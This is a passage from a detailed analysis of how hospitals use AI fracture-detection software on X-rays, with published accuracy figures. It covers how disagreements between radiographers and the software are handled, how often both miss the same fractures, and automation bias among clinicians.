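The Dutch trade publication ICT&health described the arrangement in October 2026. Radiographers used to regularly ask a radiologist for a quick opinion, often interrupting another examination. According to Daphne Hinssen, a technical physician who helps introduce AI at the hospital, these immediate consultations have fallen by 70%. Patients with a suspected fracture get to the plaster room sooner, and those without one can go home sooner. The hospital sees most of the benefit outside office hours, when a radiologist may take longer to become available. A radiologist still reports every X-ray afterwards.

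The article doesn't name the software. *Evaluatie AIFI*, a factsheet from the Dutch radiology society (NVvR), describes a national pilot in which Catharina and four other hospitals tried RBfracture. In some of the five, radiographers began to act on their own sooner, but the factsheet doesn't name those hospitals. It also warns that estimates of AI's benefits were often based on staff impressions rather than measurements.

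The 70% figure is about workload. The hospital has published no count of missed fractures or recalls, and ICT&health notes that any effect on diagnosis would need a separate evaluation. The article also doesn't say how many consultations there were before the change, when agreement is enough, or how long the definitive report usually takes. "Doubt" could mean the radiographer's own uncertainty, a doubtful result from the software, or both.

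A fall of that size is plausible. If the mix of patients stayed the same, the radiographer and the software now agree in at least 70% of the cases that used to need a call. In Valenciennes the software would have contradicted emergency doctors on one patient in five, and at Bærum radiographers departed from the AI result about as often. But consultations would also fall if radiographers got into the habit of going along with the software, and the hospital's figure can't distinguish between these explanations.

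The drop in consultations also depends on the software working. If the AI has cut them from 100 to 30 a week, say, a week without it returns them to 100, and the radiologists are interrupted more than three times as often as usual. In Leipzig, Deffaa and colleagues lost about 16 study days to failed hard drives, server shutdowns and firewall problems. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, a study of software that looks for broken ribs on chest X-rays, reports a two-week outage after a processor overloaded.

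### Breda and two other Dutch hospitals

Amphia Hospital in Breda began using BoneView in early 2026 and handles disagreement later in the process. According to ICT&health, the radiographer sends the X-ray to the software, which returns one of its three results within two minutes. Doctors use the result to decide whether the patient goes to the plaster room, to the emergency department or home. A radiologist checks every image afterwards and always informs the doctor who requested the X-ray if they disagree with the software or find an unrelated abnormality.

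That gives Amphia a clear line of communication, but the patient may have left before anyone uses it. The account also doesn't describe what a radiographer should do if they doubt the result while the patient is still there.

Amphia does not use BoneView for X-rays of the spine, skull or lungs, which a radiologist looks at immediately and in person. The skull is an obvious exclusion because BoneView isn't approved for it. Excluding the whole spine is more cautious. A 2026 review, *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, supports that choice, finding that current software does less well on spinal fractures, which vary widely and are hard to image. Catharina may have similar exclusions among its "certain situations".

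Two other hospitals rely more heavily on a negative AI result. At Tergooi, the radiographer can send the patient home when BoneView finds nothing, according to ICT&health's *AI BoneView helpt Tergooi bij analyse röntgenbeelden*. Skipr's *SKB Winterswijk laat botbreuken door AI herkennen* describes a three-month trial of the same practice at the SKB hospital in Winterswijk.

| Hospital | While the patient is there | Afterwards |
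|---|---|---|
| Catharina | Radiographer calls a radiologist if the two readings differ or there is doubt | Radiologist reports every X-ray |
| Amphia | Doctor uses the AI result to choose the next step | Radiologist tells the requesting doctor of any difference |
| Tergooi | AI negative: radiographer can send the patient home. AI positive: emergency department | Radiologist checks again and adds advice to the report |
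| Winterswijk | AI negative: home. AI positive or doubtful: emergency department | Radiologist reviews every X-ray the next day |

At Catharina, a radiographer who sees a fracture that the AI has missed must call a radiologist, so the radiographer's check is a condition for sending a patient home. Radiographers at Tergooi and Winterswijk may well look at the image too and hold back a patient whose result seems wrong, but neither account describes this as a condition.

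Catharina's rule also covers both positive and negative AI results, whereas the Vestfold procedure lets radiographers act only against negative ones. In Eindhoven, a radiographer who recognises an old fracture inside a solid box can ask the radiologist to settle the question before the patient is put in plaster.

### Using AI before or after the radiologist

In Eindhoven the AI contributes at the start, and the radiologist reads last unless there is a disagreement. Hospitals can also reverse the order. *AI for fracture diagnosis in clinical practice* (Loeffen, Zijta and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of building AI into fracture diagnosis and how each affects the AI's usefulness. In the "AI safety net", the radiologist reads first, then the AI independently reads second and flags fractures the radiologist may have overlooked. Gurabi and colleagues conclude that this significantly reduces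 missed fractures but produces more false alarms, a trade-off they think many departments would accept for injured patients.

If the Budapest hospital had added everything that only BoneView marked as a fracture to the radiologists' unaided reports in November 2023, missed fractures would have fallen from 68 to 5, but false alarms would have risen from 21 to 51. A radiologist taking a second look would reject some of those false alarms, but also some of the real fractures.

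*Artificial intelligence in virtual fracture clinics*, a review of AI tools for fracture care, calls the second-reader arrangement the most conservative, because the AI doesn't influence the first interpretation. The review also describes using AI to move suspected fractures up the reporting queue and to help decide where patients go next. It calls this last use the most advanced and says that it needs robust safety nets and a procedure for exceptions. Catharina's rule is an example of this last use, and the call to the radiologist is its procedure for exceptions.

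A second reader can create a lot of work when the condition is rare. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024), a review of AI for brain scans, includes a study in which software checked 5,965 CT scans for bleeding after a radiologist had read them. The software found two bleeds that the radiologists had missed. In 59 other scans, it missed a bleed that the radiologist had correctly reported. Sending every disagreement back to a radiologist would have required 372 re-reviews, or 186 for each corrected report.

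Reviewing disagreements about fractures should be far more productive than reviewing those about brain scans, as the Budapest figures suggest, because fractures are common in these patients. The first reader in Eindhoven is also a radiographer, who is likely to miss more than the radiologists in the brain-scan study did. Catharina's decision to send a radiologist both the cases where only the AI reports a fracture and those where only the radiographer does is therefore sensible, although the brain-scan study shows that a hospital should check whether both kinds are worth reviewing.

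Neither order helps with a fracture that the AI can't detect. Running the same software again after the radiologist's report would normally give the same negative result, so only another person offers a new chance of finding the fracture.

### When both readers miss the fracture

Suppose a clinician misses 10% of fractures and the AI misses 6%. If their errors are independent, meaning that a fracture the clinician misses is no harder than average for the AI, they both miss 0.6% of fractures (6% of 10%). If the clinician misses every fracture that the AI misses, they both miss 6%, which is the maximum because the AI misses only 6%.

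The truth is probably somewhere in between, because some fractures are hard for everybody. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 fractures are subtle, and that the clinician misses 55 of these and the AI 42. Among the 900 more obvious ones, the clinician misses 45 and the AI 18. The overall miss rates are still 10% and 6%. Even if the errors are independent within each group, both will miss about 23 subtle fractures and one obvious one. That total of 24 is four times the 6 expected if the errors were independent across all 1,000 fractures.

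| Per 1,000 fractures | Independent errors | Some fractures hard for both | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detect it | 846 | 864 | 900 |
| Only the AI detects it | 94 | 76 | 40 |
| Only the clinician detects it | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| Both miss it | 6 | 24 | 60 |

The second and third rows show the disagreements, which would prompt a call in Eindhoven. These fall from 148 to 40 as the overlap grows, while the number of fractures that both readers miss rises tenfold. So a hospital whose radiographers and software make the same mistakes will have fewer interruptions and better-looking figures because more fractures are missed by both.

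Real miss rates depend on the injury and the product. *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures shows excellent sensitivity* reports that radiologists missed 7.6% of these fractures (cracks near the top of the thigh bone where the pieces haven't moved apart) and the AI missed 1.0%, so at most 1.0% could have been missed by both. The radiologists were also unsure about another 11.2%, which would lead to a call under Catharina's rule.

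The limit is much less reassuring for RBfracture's results at three European hospitals, one of them Dutch. AuntMinnie reports sensitivities of 80% to 86%, so the software missed 14% to 20% of fractures. Used with a clinician who misses 10%, it would leave 1.4% to 2.0% undetected by both if their errors were independent, and 10% if their errors overlapped completely, because the AI would then find no fractures that the clinician had missed.

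### A wrist that both readers cleared

A good test of the rule is the case of the woman in Budapest whose broken triquetrum both the radiologist and BoneView missed. Her pain was confined to one part of the wrist. The injury was an avulsion fracture, in which a ligament or tendon pulls off a small piece of bone, and it barely showed on the X-ray.

If a radiographer in Eindhoven had also missed the fracture, the two readings would have agreed and the patient could have gone home without anyone consulting a radiologist. Because the rule also mentions doubt, a radiographer who saw nothing on the image but noticed how sore the wrist was could still call one. But the radiographer would have to treat pain as a reason for doubt, and the published account refers only to the assessment of the X-ray.

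The call might not have helped her, since a radiologist missed the fracture in Budapest. This supports Catharina's rule, because the immediate check it removes was never perfect. The Budapest radiologists, reading without AI, found no fracture in about 7% of the patients who had one. They were writing formal reports, and a radiologist who interrupts an ultrasound examination for a quick look is unlikely to do better. If the radiographer alone misses 10% and the AI alone misses 6%, together they will miss at most 6%, and probably much less. On those assumptions, agreement between them is at least as safe as the quick opinion it replaces.

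The assumptions may not hold in Eindhoven. Nobody has published its radiographers' miss rate, and the software's could be two or three times higher than 6%. The definitive report should also catch many of the fractures that both readers miss, although a late report can't undo the harm of the delay.

The radiologist who writes that report also needs to read the image afresh. Someone who knows that the radiographer and the AI both found nothing may look less carefully, and for these X-rays the radiologist is the only remaining safeguard.

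Fewer problems arise when both readings are positive, because those patients go on to see someone who treats fractures. A hospital still has to decide whether two positive readings agree if they are for fractures in different bones.

### Why studies undercount joint misses

Researchers often save time by asking an expert to re-examine only the X-rays on which the AI and the clinician disagree. The expert therefore doesn't see X-rays where both missed a fracture. If the researchers accept the clinician's report whenever the two agree, they record these patients as having no fracture and count both readings as correct.

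The effect on the results can be large. In the middle column of the table, the clinician and the AI both miss 24 of every 1,000 fractures. A study that never found those 24 would count 976 fractures, of which the clinician missed 76 (7.8%) and the AI 36 (3.7%), so both would look more accurate than they are. A hospital that multiplied the two published rates to estimate its joint misses would expect about three per 1,000 fractures, an eighth of the real number.

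The rib fracture study checked its results selectively. Its researchers used the radiology reports as the reference standard, then re-examined 11 cases in which the AI had marked a fracture that the report didn't mention. CT confirmed seven of them. This is useful evidence that radiologists miss rib fractures, but the check could only improve the software's score, because it could not reveal fractures that the software had missed, including any that the radiologists had also missed.

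The Budapest study did better because its reference diagnoses covered every X-ray, including those on which the AI and the report agreed. This revealed the triquetrum fracture, even though only the disagreements got a second review. The published sensitivities imply that BoneView and the radiologists both missed five of the 621 fractures in November and none of the 567 in February.

Those numbers are suspiciously low. If the errors were independent, the two periods together should have produced about 12 joint misses, with only about a 2% chance of five or fewer. The expected number should be even higher because some fractures are hard for everyone. Gurabi and colleagues see complementary strengths in the two kinds of reader, and perhaps BoneView is good at finding the fractures that radiologists overlook. It seems at least as likely that the reference radiologist, working from the same X-rays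 without clinical information, missed a few of the same fractures.

Catharina is well placed to count the fractures that the radiographer and the AI both miss. Its radiologists already report every X-ray, so the hospital only needs to record which ones the radiographer and the AI both called clear, and how often the report then found a fracture. Switching the software on every second day, as in Leipzig, would also show whether it changes the number of recalls. Neither count would include fractures that the radiologist also missed. To find some of those, the hospital would also have to log patients who come back without being recalled, as Nijmegen does.

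### Who reads first

All these calculations assume that the radiographer reaches a conclusion without knowing the AI result. ICT&health reports that the hospital combines the AI result with the radiographer's assessment, but not which comes first. If the radiographer has already seen "no fracture" on the screen, their agreement with the AI is much weaker evidence that the bone is intact.

Of the 60 fractures in 1,000 that the AI misses, a radiographer who reads independently and detects 90% would find 54. Each of these would be a disagreement with the AI, so a radiologist would look at it. If the radiographer sees the AI result first and defers to it in half of those 54 cases, only 27 lead to a call, and the number of fractures that both readers miss rises from 6 to 33. This happens without any change in the software or the radiographer's skill, and the radiologists would notice only that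 they received fewer calls.

Experience elsewhere suggests that this could happen. AuntMinnieEurope reports that radiographers at Bærum, who could see the AI result, overrode only 28 of 85 wrong results. Most of those errors were false alarms, so the proportion may be different for missed fractures. But if radiographers in Eindhoven also accepted two-thirds of the AI's errors, 40 of its 60 missed fractures would count as agreement. In a children's emergency department, *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* found that AI corrected 4.1% of the initial diagnoses and changed 1.5% from right to wrong.

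AuntMinnie's *ECR*, a conference report on the Berlin trainees who read each X-ray before they saw BoneView's result, notes that they also became more confident when the software agreed with them. That confidence is reasonable if the trainee has already committed to an answer, but not if the answer came from the software.

Some hospitals don't fix which reading comes first. Skipr reports that at Máxima MC, another Dutch hospital, the AI result arrives while the radiologist is making their own assessment. Whether the two readings are independent then depends on how quickly the radiologist works and whether they look at the AI result before deciding.

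In the Dutch pilot, half of the radiographers asked found the wait for the AI result disruptive in urgent cases, even though the software met its agreed processing times. But the wait could also be useful, because it gives a radiographer time to enter "fracture", "no fracture" or "unsure" before the result appears. The imaging archive could keep the result hidden until they do. The rule would then compare two separate readings, and any later change to the radiographer's reading would be on record. If a radiographer changed a "fracture" entry after seeing a negative AI result, the hospital could still treat the case as a disagreement and call the radiologist.

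## Kettering and children with brittle bones: who was right when they disagreed

The Eindhoven rule sends every disagreement to a radiologist, regardless of the bone or the patient's age. That makes it easy to follow, but an AI result that contradicts a clinician is much more likely to be right for some patients than for others. A review at an English general hospital and an experiment with children who have a rare bone disease show how much this likelihood can vary.

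### 112 disagreements at Kettering

*From subtle breaks to missed diagnoses* (Al Hajaj, Soliman and colleagues, 2026) compared RBfracture's results with radiologists' reports on 2,054 limb examinations of emergency patients at Kettering General Hospital. The paper gives the study period as three months, but its dates, 1 January to 1 March 2024, cover only two. The software and the radiologists disagreed on 112 examinations (5.5%). Only the radiologist reported a fracture in 54 of these, and only RBfracture did in the other 58.

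The study treats the radiologist's report as the correct answer, so it counts RBfracture as wrong in all 112 disagreements. On that basis, the software detected 509 of 563 fractures, a sensitivity of 90.4% (the paper reports 89.9%, which doesn't match its own counts), and its specificity was 96.1%. In Budapest, where a separate expert decided the correct answer, BoneView was right in about half of its disagreements with radiologists. Musculoskeletal specialists reviewed the disputed cases at Kettering, but the paper doesn't report whether they ever agreed with the software.

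The list of causes suggests that the radiologist may have been wrong in a few of the disagreements. One of the software's "false alarms" is attributed to a subtle fracture, so the area it marked may have contained a real break. Three of the "missed fractures" are attributed to old or healed fractures being mistaken for new ones. If the radiologist made that mistake, RBfracture was right to leave them unmarked.

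Of the 54 missed fractures, 50 were subtle or barely displaced. Of the 58 false alarms, 53 came from artificial joints, worn joints or growth plates (the bands of cartilage near the ends of a child's bones, which look like dark lines on an X-ray). A clinician can often anticipate these false alarms before opening the image, because they know the patient is nine years old or has a metal hip. They have no similar warning that the software will miss a hairline crack, unless the examination suggests a fracture.

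Most of the missed fractures were in the wrist and hand, followed by the ankle and knee. That doesn't show that RBfracture is worse at wrists, because people often injure their wrists and hands, and the paper doesn't report how many wrists RBfracture analysed. The Bærum figures are more useful because they include each body part's share of examinations.

Al Hajaj and colleagues also looked up what happened to the patients:

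| | Fracture missed by RBfracture | False alarm by RBfracture |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture clinic or other outpatient follow-up | 33 | 31 |
| CT or MRI | 8 | 8 |
| Sent home or treated without surgery | 10 | 9 |
| Admitted to hospital | 3 | 6 |
| Not accounted for | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 54 | 58 |

The paper concludes that the missed fractures had more clinical impact and that the false alarms mainly used resources. The table only weakly supports this, because its two columns are nearly the same and the hospital admitted more of the patients with false alarms than of those with missed fractures. The paper says that some of the missed fractures needed surgery, but its outcome categories don't include surgery.

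More importantly, these outcomes don't show how the AI result affected patients. A patient with a broken wrist goes to the fracture clinic whether or not the software marked the break, and a frail person who has fallen may need admission even without a fracture. To identify harm, the researchers would have needed to know what the emergency clinician first decided, whether the clinician had seen the AI result, and how long the right treatment took to start.

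### Two other English audits

In NICE's collection of comments on the draft guidance, *Artificial intelligence technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care*, the East Midlands Imaging Network, which includes Kettering, described a smaller audit of RBfracture at the same hospital. Kettering wanted to know whether the software could give emergency clinicians a sound second opinion, and whether it would cost less than reporting radiographers.

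The audit settled disagreements more fairly than the later review did. One reporter read each X-ray and recorded whether RBfracture was right. A second did the same without seeing the first's record, and a third decided when the two disagreed. Across 319 examinations, the software had a sensitivity of 93.7% and a specificity of 93.4%, or roughly six missed fractures and 14 false alarms. The differences from the larger review could easily be due to chance. The hospital found gaps in accuracy during the first three months and tried an upgrade in the next three. The network doesn't say which version produced these figures.

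The unnamed department recorded about 15% false positives and 5% false negatives, a very different balance of errors from Kettering's. If these are shares of the patients without and with a fracture, respectively, 1,000 patients with Kettering's mix of injuries would produce about 109 false alarms and 14 missed fractures. At the rates in Kettering's larger review, they would produce 28 false alarms and 26 missed fractures. A clinician who moved from Kettering to the unnamed department would need to become much more sceptical of the software's boxes and somewhat more trusting of its negative results.

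Many of the tool's false alarms came from hip X-rays, which it was originally designed for. The imaging staff still considered the tool safe and effective for triage. The imaging department had no backlog and reported every X-ray by the next day, so the emergency department expected little extra protection from keeping the tool.

### Children whose bones break easily

Osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease, is an inherited condition that affects about one person in 10,000. Children with it may break the same bone repeatedly, and the healed breaks leave the bone misshapen, which can hide a new break. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested Milvue's software on 336 X-rays of 48 children with the condition at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. Milvue had not trained the software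 specifically for fragile bones.

Seven radiologists with a special interest in children's imaging read the X-rays without AI, then read them again at least eight weeks later with the software's boxes. Two senior children's radiologists, who also had the clinical details and any earlier X-rays, decided which bones were broken. They identified 206 fractures, of which 166 were already healing, so the test differs from typical emergency department work.

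The software raised a false alarm in 18 of the 42 examinations without a fracture, a specificity of 57%. Its sensitivity was 86%. Pauling and colleagues cite an earlier study of other children in which the same product had a specificity of 85% and a sensitivity of 94%. A hospital that relied on those published figures would badly overestimate the software's accuracy in children with brittle bones.

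The researchers then picked out 86 instances in which at least five of the seven radiologists, reading without AI, disagreed with the software. The radiologists were right in 76 of them (88%). The software had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76 and raised a false alarm in 24. The software was right in the other ten, where the radiologists had reported a nonexistent fracture seven times and missed a real one three times. One of those three was a fresh break at the top of a girl's thigh bone, which the software marked and five of the seven radiologists missed.

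The 88% figure is too high for a radiologist working alone, because the majority is wrong only when at least five people make the same mistake. Counting both missed fractures and false alarms, the average radiologist made about 100 errors without AI and the software made 142. If they had never made the same error, all 242 errors would have been disagreements, and the radiologist would have been right in 142 of them, or 59%. Any shared errors would raise that share. A lone radiologist was therefore still more likely to be right than the software, but probably by a smaller margin than the majority figure suggests.

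### When the AI talked radiologists out of a fracture

With the software's help, the radiologists classified 90.7% of examinations correctly, up from 83.4%, even though the software alone managed only 74.8%. They could benefit from a weaker partner because they chose which of its results to accept. They were much better at choosing in one direction than in the other:

| Change that brought the radiologist into line with the AI | Average number per radiologist | Share that were correct |
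|---|---|---|
| Added a fracture | 14 | 89% |
| Removed a fracture | 35 | 54% |

A box drawn by the software gave the radiologist a specific place to check, while the absence of a box gave them a reason to doubt what they had seen but no new evidence to examine. Removing a fracture to match the software was correct only slightly more than half the time.

A 15-year-old boy had three fractures in his left leg, two of them fresh, and the software marked none. A few radiologists had spotted the fresh fractures on their first reading, but some of them changed their answer after seeing the AI result. By contrast, when the software wrongly marked the growth plate of a 12-year-old's thigh bone as a fracture, none of the radiologists agreed with it.

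The radiologists also agreed with one another more often. Pauling and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which shows how much two readers agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose that two readers each report a fracture in 60% of examinations, roughly as these radiologists did. If they decided at random, both would report a fracture in 36% of examinations and both would report none in 16%, so they would agree on 52%. Kappa is the share of the remaining 48% on which they also agree:

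kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that two radiologists agree no more often than chance would predict, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agree. The researchers averaged kappa across every pair of radiologists, and the average for whole examinations rose from 0.52 to 0.74. In this example, that corresponds to agreeing on about 88% of examinations instead of 77%.

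Kappa measures how much readers agree, not whether they are right. If all seven radiologists had copied the software, their kappa would have been 1, but their accuracy would have fallen from 83.4% to 74.8%. In the study, accuracy and agreement both rose with the AI when measured by whole examination. When measured by individual fracture, agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.66 while sensitivity fell from 79.9% to 77.1%. The average radiologist missed about 47 fractures with the AI and 41 without it, but raised 22 fewer false alarms with it. Better agreement after a hospital introduces AI may therefore mean that its staff now miss the same fractures.

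Some of the improvement may have come from reading the examinations a second time rather than from the AI. Every radiologist read first without AI and then with it, and the study had no comparison group that read twice without it. In the second round, each radiologist corrected on average about eight more examinations than they changed from right to wrong. Almost a third of that gain came from changes that went against the AI result, which suggests that a second look helped even without the AI's input.

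### Hips, ribs and spines

Reliability also varies with the bone. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* compares body parts across studies published since 2021:

| Body part | Software alone | Clinician using software | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip | High | Very high | Hidden or barely displaced fractures |
| Limbs in general | High | High | Differences between products and types of fracture |
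| Wrist and hand | Moderate to high | High | More false alarms |
| Ribs | Moderate | Moderate to high | More false alarms, which can lead to CT scans |
| Upper and lower back | Low to moderate | Variable | Very different kinds of fracture |
| Neck | Low | Low to moderate | Dangerous missed fractures |

The ratings are the reviewers' own judgements rather than formal grades. The reviewers attribute the poor results for the neck mainly to the X-rays, in which bones overlap and part of the spine may be out of view. Doctors often confirm neck fractures with CT, so researchers may be testing the software on breaks that are barely visible on X-ray.

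Many hospitals won't have an AI result for the spine. Of the five products that NICE considered, only BoneView covers the upper and lower back, and none covers the neck.

Even the strong result for hips should be interpreted cautiously, because a hip fracture may not show on an X-ray at all. NICE already recommends offering MRI or CT when staff suspect a hip fracture that the X-ray doesn't show, and considering MRI as the first scan for a suspected scaphoid fracture. A negative AI result is not a reason to skip the scan when an older person can't put weight on a painful leg.

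The body part in which readers detect fractures more reliably can differ between adults and children. NICE's committee papers include two studies of readers using BoneView. In adults, the readers detected 80% of hand and wrist fractures and 87% of foot and ankle fractures. In children and young adults, they detected 87% in the hand and wrist but only 71% in the foot and ankle. The exact figures are uncertain because the readers were different and each group had only 30 to 44 fractures, but a table that ranks body parts without mentioning age could mislead a children's department.

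Performance also varies by hospital. AuntMinnie reports that RBfracture detected 75% of wrist, hand and finger fractures at one of three European hospitals, and 91% and 94% at the other two. The 2026 review found that performance dropped noticeably in patients with fractures of more than one bone.

### How much weight a contradiction deserves

Keeping the clinician the same and changing only the software's accuracy shows the effect on a single decision. Suppose a quarter of patients have a fracture, and the clinician misses 10% of fractures and wrongly reports a fracture in 5% of patients without one. Suppose also that the clinician's errors are independent of the software's.

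| Software performs as it did in | AI marks a fracture, clinician sees none: chance the AI is right | AI finds nothing, clinician sees a fracture: chance the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Kettering's larger review | 45% | 63% |
| The unnamed department | 18% | 74% |
| Children with osteogenesis imperfecta | 7% | 41% |

These figures are illustrative, because the errors would overlap in practice and the fracture rate among children in the London study was far higher than one in four. Most of the drop in the middle column comes from the software's low specificity. When it marks fractures in more than 40% of patients who don't have one, a competent reader can learn very little from a new box.

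As in Budapest, any single rule for settling disagreements would harm some patients. Accepting every box might be tolerable in a department like Kettering's, where nearly half of the contested boxes in this example mark real fractures, but it would put many children with brittle bones in unnecessary casts. Always trusting the clinician would be sensible for those children, but in the first row it would discard the software's most useful warnings. Even the direction of the disagreement means something different in each row.

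The clinician's response should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Missing a real neck fracture can be dangerous, so a box the software draws there may justify an urgent opinion even if such boxes are usually false. A doubtful mark on a worn finger joint may not, because a mistake there would do little harm and the patient can come back.

Some patients need special handling before anyone compares the AI's reading with the clinician's. In comments to NICE, one respondent urged caution with children, vulnerable adults and anyone who can't give a clear account of the injury, because a fracture may be a sign of abuse. Mid Yorkshire said that rickets and osteomalacia, which soften bones, are common among its patients, and NICE added this to its guidance. A hospital could exclude certain patients or body parts from the software, but excluding patients works only if the person using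 it knows that the patient belongs to an excluded group.

### No published incident of harm

Web searches found no published incident in which a disagreement between fracture software and a clinician led to harm. The searches were for US device reports, notices from the UK regulator (the MHRA) and investigations by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body. They did not cover other countries' incident registers.

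*Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a count of reports to the US FDA by the consultancy Hardian Health, lists no adverse events or recalls for nine fracture-detection products. It also lists none for 235 other AI products in nine further categories, including software that looks for cancer. Hardian Health argues that people are failing to report problems, which is far more likely than 244 products never contributing to one. At Kettering alone, RBfracture missed 54 fractures in two months.

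Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched more widely. They checked 903 AI devices of all kinds against US reports and safety notices from 18 European countries, up to August 2024. They found nothing in either source for 826 devices, but manufacturers had recalled 22 of these, about half of all the recalled devices in the study. A device with no reports or notices can therefore still have a problem serious enough for a recall.

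Some reports about other AI devices do describe harm. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 16% of 266 US reports on machine-learning devices described actual harm. Mammography accounted for 69% of the reports, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. Nobody knows how many patients the devices were used on, so these figures can't show how often harm occurs.

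Fracture disagreements are particularly easy to leave unrecorded. US hospitals and manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but individual clinicians report voluntarily. If a product's published sensitivity is 90%, staff may regard a missed fracture as normal performance rather than a malfunction. The FDA describes the clinical user as the person who makes the main diagnostic decisions, so a hospital that investigates may record a clinician's misreading without mentioning that the software had marked the bone.

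The closest published evidence is the missed finger fracture at Bærum, which could have delayed a patient's care. Researchers found it by checking the AI's errors against what happened to the patients, without waiting for someone to report it.

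## Why clinicians follow or overrule the AI, and who is blamed

A clinician may know how often fracture software is wrong about a particular bone and still handle a disagreement with it badly. Automation bias may lead them to give up a correct reading for a wrong AI result. They may also keep a wrong reading when the AI is right.

*Artificial intelligence for fracture diagnosis in orthopedic X-rays* (2023), a review in the journal SICOT-J, illustrates automation bias with a shoulder X-ray. The image shows a small, smooth-edged piece of bone beside the shoulder socket, probably left by an old injury. The AI tool BoneView marked it as a doubtful new fracture. Of the 24 people who read the image in an experiment, 15 mistook it for a new fracture without any help. Four correctly called it old but changed their answer after seeing the AI result, and five were right both times. Because the image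 was hand-picked, it can't show how often AI results change correct answers.

### How often people abandon a correct reading

The most useful figures for fractures come from a Leipzig study, *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*. Two trainee surgeons and a trainee radiologist, none with more than two years' experience of reading children's X-rays, read 1,672 examinations. They knew each child's history and committed to an answer before seeing RBfracture's result.

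The trainees were initially wrong in about 12.5% of cases. With the software's help, they corrected 4.1% of their diagnoses, or roughly a third of their errors, but changed another 1.5% from right to wrong. RBfracture was wrong in about 13% of examinations. If all the changes from right to wrong followed the software's errors, trainees gave up a correct answer about one time in nine when it was wrong.

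The trainees mostly changed their minds when they were unsure. Their average confidence before a change was about 1.4 to 2.1 on a scale from 1 (uncertain) to 4 (certain). Two of the three also became significantly less confident when they switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. A clinician who feels less confident after changing a diagnosis has a good reason to ask someone else.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones with much weaker software, which was right on only 12 of 21 examinations of the arm and hand. Each participant read up to three examinations, first alone, then with a map of the areas the software had relied on, and finally with its diagnosis and percentage confidence.

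After seeing the AI's diagnosis, students reported changing their minds 33% of the time and qualified radiographers 19%. When the software was right, the students improved by 13 percentage points and the radiographers by 15. When it was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by about 10 points and the radiographers' by about 4. The radiographers seem to have been better at choosing which advice to accept, although the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. High displayed confidence did not guarantee a correct answer, since the software gave one wrong answer with 99.3% confidence.

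These were poor conditions for reading X-rays. Many participants used their phones, and before seeing any AI advice they were right only about half the time. They might have trusted themselves more on a proper screen.

Two experiments with other kinds of scan separate readers by experience more finely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine people looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. The table shows how a wrong AI result changed performance:

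| | Least experienced | Intermediate | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm and hand X-rays diagnosed correctly | 59% → 49% | not tested | 69% → 64% |
| Mammograms graded correctly | 80% → 20% | 81% → 25% | 82% → 46% |
| Brain scans rated clear, despite a false AI mark | 63% → 23% | 60% → 47% | 63% → 63% |

The mammography figures are probably a worst case, because the researchers built up trust in the AI before introducing errors. The most experienced group in the aneurysm study showed no automation bias, but it seems to have had only three members. Experience therefore reduces automation bias but does not reliably remove it.

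Junior staff usually have the most to gain from the software, so a hospital can't solve the problem by reserving it for senior staff. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of software that detects collapsed lungs, points out that junior doctors benefit most from correct alerts and can also be harmed most by wrong ones. Emergency specialists in that study also improved markedly on subtle cases, so experienced doctors need help with some images too.

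People follow AI for different reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed their assessment of a mammogram after seeing the AI result. When they changed the grade, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and a similar number said they trusted it more than their own judgement. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Looking again at a marked area is sensible even if the mark turns out to be false, but becoming more confident without looking again does not make the patient safer.

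Oxford's FRACT-AI study should eventually give better figures for British emergency staff. Under the protocol by Novak, Ather and colleagues, 18 people from six professions, including emergency nurse practitioners and physiotherapists, read 500 X-rays without the AI tool BoneView and again with it about a month later. One aim is to find out whether clinicians make more mistakes when the AI is wrong. The researchers expected to finish collecting data by March 2024, but searches in December 2026 found no published results. The results will show little about the effect of seniority within a profession, because the plan includes only one junior, one middle-grade and one senior reader from each.

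### When a correct alert makes no difference

The Leipzig figures also show that trainees left out fractures the AI had correctly marked. RBfracture missed 60 of the 936 fractures. The trainees missed an average of 129 before they saw its results and 100 afterwards. At most 60 of those 100 could have been fractures that the software also missed, so the trainees left out an average of at least 40 that it had marked.

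Some of those marks may have been low-confidence ones, which RBfracture shows with a question mark and the study counted as positive. Low-confidence marks made up 90% of the software's false alarms, so a doctor who notices this may start to discount them.

Pride or a wish to be consistent could also play a part. The researchers suggest that the trainees may have been less willing to change their minds because they had just committed to an answer. Both mistakes can occur in the same department. At Bærum, radiographers let 57 AI errors stand and overrode 176 correct AI results.

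### Which results Danish emergency staff trust

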